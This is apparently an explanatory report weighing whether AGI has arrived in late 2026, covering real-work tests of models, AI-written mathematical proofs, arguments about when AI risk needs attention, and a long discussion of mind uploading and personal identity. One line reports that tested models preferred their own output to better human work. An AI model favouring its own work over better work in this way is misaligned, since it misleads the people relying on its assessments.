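In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task, although two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

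GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 percent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, even though the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmarks. So a weaker version of the sceptics' second step still holds, which is that skill on benchmarks carries over only partly to real work, and how much varies by model. However, one organisation's tasks are a narrow sample, and research may demand more independent judgement than many freelance projects with a clear brief.

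In mathematics, AI has gone well beyond the level of an ordinary employee. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a problem open since the late 1970s, as Aaronson described in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The problem compares two quantities that one can calculate from a square table of numbers. For a table with rows a, b and c, d, they are:

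- determinant = ad − bc
- permanent = ad + bc

In larger tables, the determinant and the permanent are both sums of a huge number of products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut, so the number of steps grows only about as fast as the cube of the table's width. The proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut and that the number of additions and multiplications it needs eventually exceeds any fixed power of the width.

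Earlier that month, a system built by the startup Physical Superintelligence proved the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which limits the advantage of quantum computers on certain problems. It found the proof on the third day of a run, according to The Quantum Insider's *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups* (November 2026).

These proofs answer the objection, which Yampolskiy traces to Ada Lovelace in the nineteenth century, that a computing machine cannot originate anything. They don't show that AI can be as original in every field. Software can check each step of a formal proof, so an AI system can try many approaches and discard those that fail. METR's time horizons are based largely on software tasks, which offer similar feedback. No program can check as reliably whether a research report has picked out the right findings.

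### How the definition changes the verdict

People who agree on all these results can still disagree about whether AGI exists, because they use the term differently. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work.

| Definition of AGI | Relevant evidence | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A machine that people mistake for a person | Jones and Bergen's experiment | Yes, in short written conversations |
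| A system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Remote Labor Index | No, since the best model matches professionals on only 41.3 percent of projects |
| A system that can do roughly the full range of people's intellectual work | All the tests above | Close in range, but not in reliability |
| A system that can do everything any human can do | Epoch AI's test | No |

The third definition, which this report uses, leaves the most room for disagreement. A model can attempt nearly any task that involves text or software, which would have surprised a sceptic in 2015. But if "can do" means meeting the standard of a competent employee, Epoch AI's results show a clear gap. The fourth definition corresponds to Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 and is much more demanding, because no single person can do everything that at least one human can do.

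Vague definitions are less of a problem for predictions about the effects of AI. Goertzel credits the philosopher David Chalmers with showing that arguments for a singularity don't need a precise definition of intelligence, only the premise that some important abilities keep improving with technology. For instance, a system that could automate AI research might transform the world while failing at other work that people find easy.

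### From distance to low risk

Some sceptics argue that AGI's dangers need little attention now because AGI is far away. Michael Shermer, the publisher of *Skeptic* magazine, wrote in *Scientific American* that no apocalyptic prediction had come true and that AI had developed gradually, so "we have plenty of time" to build fail-safe systems.

The record of failed predictions is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be around to count a prediction of human extinction that came true. Any surviving society will find that all such predictions have failed. The rise in the Remote Labor Index also shows that gradual progress in the past doesn't guarantee plenty of time.

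Yampolskiy replies that even if AGI is far off, making it safe may take even longer. If AGI is T years away and the safety work takes S years, the work must start within T − S years to finish in time. With AGI 50 years away and 30 years of work to do, it could wait 20 years. If the work takes 60 years, it should have started ten years ago. Deciding whether the work can wait therefore requires an estimate of S as well as T, and nobody has a reliable estimate of S. Yampolskiy adds that AGI might also come sooner than expected.

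This reply assumes that early work would be useful. According to a common objection, described by a commenter in *Steelmaning AI risk critiques*, AGI is so far away that nobody knows what it will be like, so researchers would have to build on a long chain of guesses. Yampolskiy answers that researchers have already published a good deal on AI safety. That shows they can work on the subject, but not that their results will apply to the systems people eventually build. The objection has weakened as AI has improved, because researchers can now test safety methods on capable general-purpose models instead of imagined ones.

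An AI researcher quoted in Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* compared AI safety to containment in nuclear fusion, which fusion researchers treat as one of the main problems of their field. The comparison supports working on safety alongside capability. But fusion researchers have to solve containment because a reactor can't operate without it, whereas an unsafe AI system might work well enough to sell.

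Bostrom argues, in Goertzel's summary, that even a 1 percent chance that AGI is near deserves careful attention, because AGI would probably lead to superintelligence and then, unless people met very particular conditions, to human extinction. If early AGI carried a 10 percent chance of extinction, the combined risk would be one in a thousand. That risk would be intolerable for an aircraft flight, and even more so for all of humanity.

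The 10 percent is only an illustration, and most of the disagreement is about that figure. Goertzel thought Bostrom and Yudkowsky had some logical basis for their fears but often treated arguments about how bad the worst case could be as evidence that it was likely. Yampolskiy goes too far in the other direction when he multiplies even the tiniest probability by the "infinite value of the Universe". By that reasoning, every conceivable threat to the universe would be infinitely important, and nobody could decide which to work on first.

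## Whether a mind can be uploaded

Rothman's known writing doesn't show whether he thought mind uploading was impossible, far off or merely oversold. Other critics have objected that nobody could record and reproduce enough of a brain, and that even a perfect copy would be a different person.

*Skeptic* magazine printed an attack on uploading and a defence of it in the same issue. Peter Kassan, in *Uploading Your Mind Does Not Compute*, pointed out that a mind is not a computer file and that brains have no port for copying one. The proposal must therefore be to record a brain and simulate it. The neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth (2015), in *An argument for the scientific and technical plausibility of mind uploading*, defended that proposal as a distant but achievable goal. It relies on whole brain emulation, a computer model detailed enough to reproduce what a particular brain does, and has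 five steps:

1. Preserve the brain, or scan it alive.
2. Extract its structure, including the connections between neurons.
3. Infer how each neuron and connection behaves.
4. Run the model with a real or simulated body.
5. Show that the result is the same person.

### Preserving and scanning

No existing scanner can record a living brain in enough detail to upload a mind, as the physicist Richard Jones explains in *Your mind will not be uploaded*, on his blog Soft Machines. Magnetic resonance imaging works on an intact brain but resolves details of about a millimetre, and the thinnest nerve fibres are thousands of times smaller, at a few hundred nanometres across. Electron microscopes can resolve these fibres, but only in thin sections of dead tissue. Some advocates of uploading hope that tiny robots will one day read the brain from inside, but Jones thinks this is much harder than they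 suppose.

The brain therefore has to be preserved before it decays. Freethought Blogs' *and everyone gets a robot pony* (2012) objected that ultra-rapid freezing works only to a depth of microns, because ice crystals disrupt the tissue further in, and that tissue degenerates while a chemical fixative takes effect. Robert McIntyre and Greg Fahy later combined fixation with cooling. They pumped fixative through anaesthetised animals' arteries, added a substance that prevents ice crystals over the next four hours, then cooled the brains to −135 °C. The rewarmed brains had no visible cracks or other large defects.

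In *Ken Hayworth’s personal response to MIT Technology Review article*, Hayworth wrote that companies that freeze their customers often got far worse results than the laboratory did. He wanted the companies to stop selling the service until they had shown in animals that it preserved the whole brain.

Kassan also claimed that nobody could slice a brain without destroying countless synapses, the junctions where neurons pass signals. Hayworth replied that he and others had been slicing brain tissue without such damage for years, on a small scale. His laboratory used a beam of ions to remove layers as thin as 5 nanometres and photographed each new surface. He had also cut tissue into slabs 20 microns thick with almost no loss and joined the images by computer.

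The remaining difficulty is scale. Hayworth thinks a resolution of 10 nanometres is enough to trace every connection. At that resolution, a brain of 1.2 litres contains about 1.2 × 10²¹ points, and storing one byte for each would take over a billion terabytes. He estimated that 3,000 of the fastest microscopes of the time would need ten years to scan one human brain. If tracing got one in a million of the brain's 100 trillion synapses wrong, the result would contain 100 million mistakes, and nobody knows how many a mind could tolerate.

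### What a connectome leaves out

Successful tracing would produce a connectome, a map of the connections between the neurons. It would not be enough to predict what the neurons do. Suppose that neurons A and B both connect to neuron C, that each signal raises C's voltage by 6 millivolts, and that C fires when its voltage is 10 millivolts above its resting level. Between signals the extra voltage V leaks away:

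V(t) = V(0) × e^(−t/τ)

Here τ is a time constant that varies between neurons. The table shows four possible outcomes.

| Signals from A and B | τ of C | Peak voltage of C | Does C fire? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Together | Any | 12 mV | Yes |
| 20 milliseconds apart | 20 ms | 8.2 mV | No |
| 20 milliseconds apart | 60 ms | 10.3 mV | Yes |
| Together, but B inhibits C | Any | 0 mV | No |

The wiring diagram is the same in every row. An emulation would also need values like these for every neuron and synapse, and the values can change as the brain learns.

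The roundworm *C. elegans* shows that this is a practical problem. It has only 302 neurons, but Fight Aging!'s *Neuroscientists Are Also Capable of Incoherent Arguments Against Cryonics* quotes a neuroscientist who studies the worm as saying that the static map of their connections was not enough to simulate it. Scientists had known those connections for 30 years by then.

Jones takes the engineering objection further. Engineers can emulate a phone's processor without tracking its atoms because its designers gave the circuits clear thresholds, which keep small physical differences from changing a 0 into a 1. The digital description is therefore complete. Nobody designed the brain, and Jones sees no reason to expect its information processing to be so cleanly separated from its physical details. Brain activity continually alters the synapses that carry it. He argues that the basic unit of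 biological information processing is the molecule, since proteins that change shape in response to their surroundings control both the firing of neurons and the strengthening of synapses. A true simulation would then have to track molecules, which no foreseeable computer could do for a whole brain.

Jones concludes that nobody now alive will be uploaded. He is much less certain that uploading will never happen, but he tentatively suggests that quantum randomness in the forces between molecules might make it impossible in principle. A commenter replied that this would only restrict the kind of machine that could run a mind, and Jones conceded that his argument depended on a big "if".

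Hayworth's best evidence concerns memory. The size of a synapse and other features visible under an electron microscope are strongly correlated with its strength, so a scan can supply some of the missing values. In one experiment, researchers marked synapses that had recently grown as mice learned a task, then shrank those synapses with a flash of light. The mice got worse at the task. The experiment shows that those synapses were necessary for the memory, but not that their visible structure would be enough to reconstruct it.

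Jones also objects that a dead brain has lost its electrical state. But Hayworth (2010) points out in *Killed by bad philosophy* that surgeons sometimes cool patients so deeply that patterned brain activity stops for up to an hour. If patients keep their memories and character through this, neither can depend on uninterrupted electrical activity.

An emulation also doesn't have to match every molecule. Molecules in a living brain move at random and the body keeps replacing them, yet people stay recognisably themselves. An emulation could leave out any detail that varies this much without affecting thought or behaviour. Nobody has established which details those are, so uploading may still be very far off, as Jones says, even if he is wrong about the molecules.

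### Emulating a fruit fly

Freethought Blogs' *We’ll get brain-uploading about the time we get teleportation* (2015) quotes the neuroscientist Kenneth Miller, who argued in 2015 that connectomics had mapped only a tiny piece of brain. Researchers have since mapped the whole brain of a fruit fly, and in March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems presented a working model of one. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), the model has 139,255 neurons and roughly 50 million synapses. Each neuron adds up its inputs, leaks voltage and fires at a threshold, much like neuron C above. When connected to a simulated body, the model makes it walk, turn and groom its antennae.

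A newer map covers the male fly's central nervous system. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced the complete male brain, and Nexithon Technologies says the full map contains 166,700 neurons.

| Nervous system | Neurons | How many times larger the human brain is | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | 285 million | Complete map |
| Fruit fly, Eon Systems' model | 139,255 | 618,000 | Walking, turning and grooming, but no learning |
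| Male fruit fly | 166,700 | 516,000 | Complete map |
| Human | About 86 billion | 1 | No complete map or emulation |

The comparison by synapses is less favourable still, since the human brain has at least two million times as many as Eon Systems' model.

The fly is evidence against Jones's view that a simulation must track molecules, at least for simple behaviour, because a crude model of each neuron was enough to produce recognisable movements. However, uploading is meant to reproduce an individual, and nearly all fruit flies walk and groom, so these movements don't show that the model reproduces the particular fly whose brain it came from. It is also hard to tell from the movements alone how much is due to the brain model and how much to the design of the simulated body.

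The model also can't form memories, because it has no rules for changing its synapses with experience. This supports Jones's point about values that change over time. A person uploaded this way would remember nothing that happened after the upload, even if every old memory survived. IFLScience's *How Close Are Scientists To Creating "Digital Twins" Of Human Brains?* (2026) sets a higher standard for a digital twin, which would recreate a single brain and keep its ability to learn and adapt.

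By September, programmers had put versions of the fly's brain into *Minecraft*, *Doom* and trading bots. In *The Fruit Fly Brain That Woke Up in Minecraft*, Pinheiro (2026) described these projects with enthusiasm but said they were not mind uploading.

A Stanford initiative is trying to model the human brain by training a system on data that scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts about whether this is feasible or useful. Even if the system predicted a brain's responses well, it might do so by a different internal process from the brain's. That difference would matter if a mind depends on how the brain works as well as on what it does.

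### Andreadis and the readers of H+

The biologist Athena Andreadis (2009) raised both objections with H+ Magazine's readers in *Ghost in the Shell*. She argued that a mind is a product of its specific brain, so moving it elsewhere without that brain is "intrinsically impossible". She said the original person would still die, and the new one would start to diverge from the original once it became conscious. She thought the process would be an excellent way to leave a memorial or "a clone-like descendant", but would not make anyone immortal.

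Andreadis also argued that a mind needs a body. Much of the brain interprets signals from the body and its surroundings, and without those signals it can misjudge or even hallucinate, as when people feel pain in a missing limb. This is a good argument against running a brain in isolation, but engineers could supply a simulated body, as Eon Systems did for its fly. Her warning that processing at light speed would probably cause madness is weaker, because operators could run an emulation at ordinary brain speed.

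Some readers were scornful, and one, quoted by Weird Things, compared the discussion to cavemen imagining humanity's future by asking whether stone weapons could solve "the cave-bear problem". He had a point about the engineering, since nobody knows what people will be able to build in 10,000 years. But better technology wouldn't answer the objection that the original dies, because that objection already assumes a perfect copy.

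In the same post, Fish compared faith in future engineers to prayer. He argued that computers don't work like brains and that engineers would have to redesign them from scratch to simulate a brain. The fly model is evidence against the need for a redesign. A computer doesn't have to resemble what it simulates, though a poor match can make the simulation very slow.

Readers of Andreadis's own blog were friendlier, and one joked that he expected to live in an armoured robot with laser cannons by 2040. In the comments on *Another Double Hit!*, Andreadis said that a complex enough simulation would probably be conscious and would be a full person with moral claims of its own, but she denied that it would be the original.

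### Whether the copy is the same person

The physicist Mark Gubrud made the identity objection in The New Atlantis. He argued that advocates of uploading deny believing in souls but always need a word for whatever moves from the brain to the machine. The roboticist Hans Moravec called it a "pattern" and a "process", and Kurzweil also used "pattern". Gubrud argued that if nothing exists except the brain and its activity, then a machine that scans and dismantles the brain has moved nothing, but has killed one person and built another who resembles them. Hopkins makes the same objection but accepts that the technology may be feasible, according to the abstract in Fight Aging!'s *Mind Uploading at the International Journal of Machine Consciousness*.

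Moravec had tried to avoid this conclusion by proposing to replace the brain gradually. A robot surgeon simulates a few neurons, checks that the simulation predicts their firing, and then replaces the neurons with the simulation. The rest of the brain receives the same signals as before, so the patient notices nothing. The surgeon repeats this until the skull is empty. Stolyarov also distinguishes gradual replacement from copying.

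Hayworth begins his version with the retina, which turns light into signals for the brain. If an artificial retina sent exactly the same signals, the patient would see. The same reasoning applies to the visual cortex and every other part of the brain, since neuroscientists have found no group of neurons that a simulation could never replace. This is a strong argument that an emulation could behave like a person and probably be conscious.

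Moravec's scenario is weaker as an argument that the original survives. Gubrud replied that failing to notice a change doesn't prove survival, because someone killed instantly by a bomb wouldn't notice anything either. But Moravec's patient is awake and talking throughout, so Gubrud needs to explain at what stage the patient dies, or how someone can die gradually without any change in what they say or do.

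Hayworth answers the charge that an upload is "just a copy" by saying that a copy of a program is that program. He accepts that two copies of a person could share the same past and then lead separate lives. But if person A is the same individual as each of two copies, B and C, then B and C must be one individual, even when B is in pain and C is asleep. Two computers can have the same program in common, but someone afraid of dying usually wants one particular life to continue.

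Gubrud's own account also has a difficulty. A commenter asked why people don't lose their identity as their bodies replace the proteins in their cells. Gubrud answered that each person is a single body, continuous from birth to death, and that "no deeper fact" justifies the notion of personal identity. But if there is no deeper fact, his rule looks like a choice about how to use the words "same person", and advocates of uploading could choose a different one.

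Rothman's definition of death, the condition from which nobody can bring you back, runs into the same problem. Suppose engineers in 2300 emulate a brain that a surgeon preserved today. If the emulation is the patient, the patient was never dead by Rothman's definition, but if it is only a copy, the patient died in the operating theatre. No test of memory or behaviour could show which is true, because in both cases the emulation would remember going under the anaesthetic and believe it had woken up.
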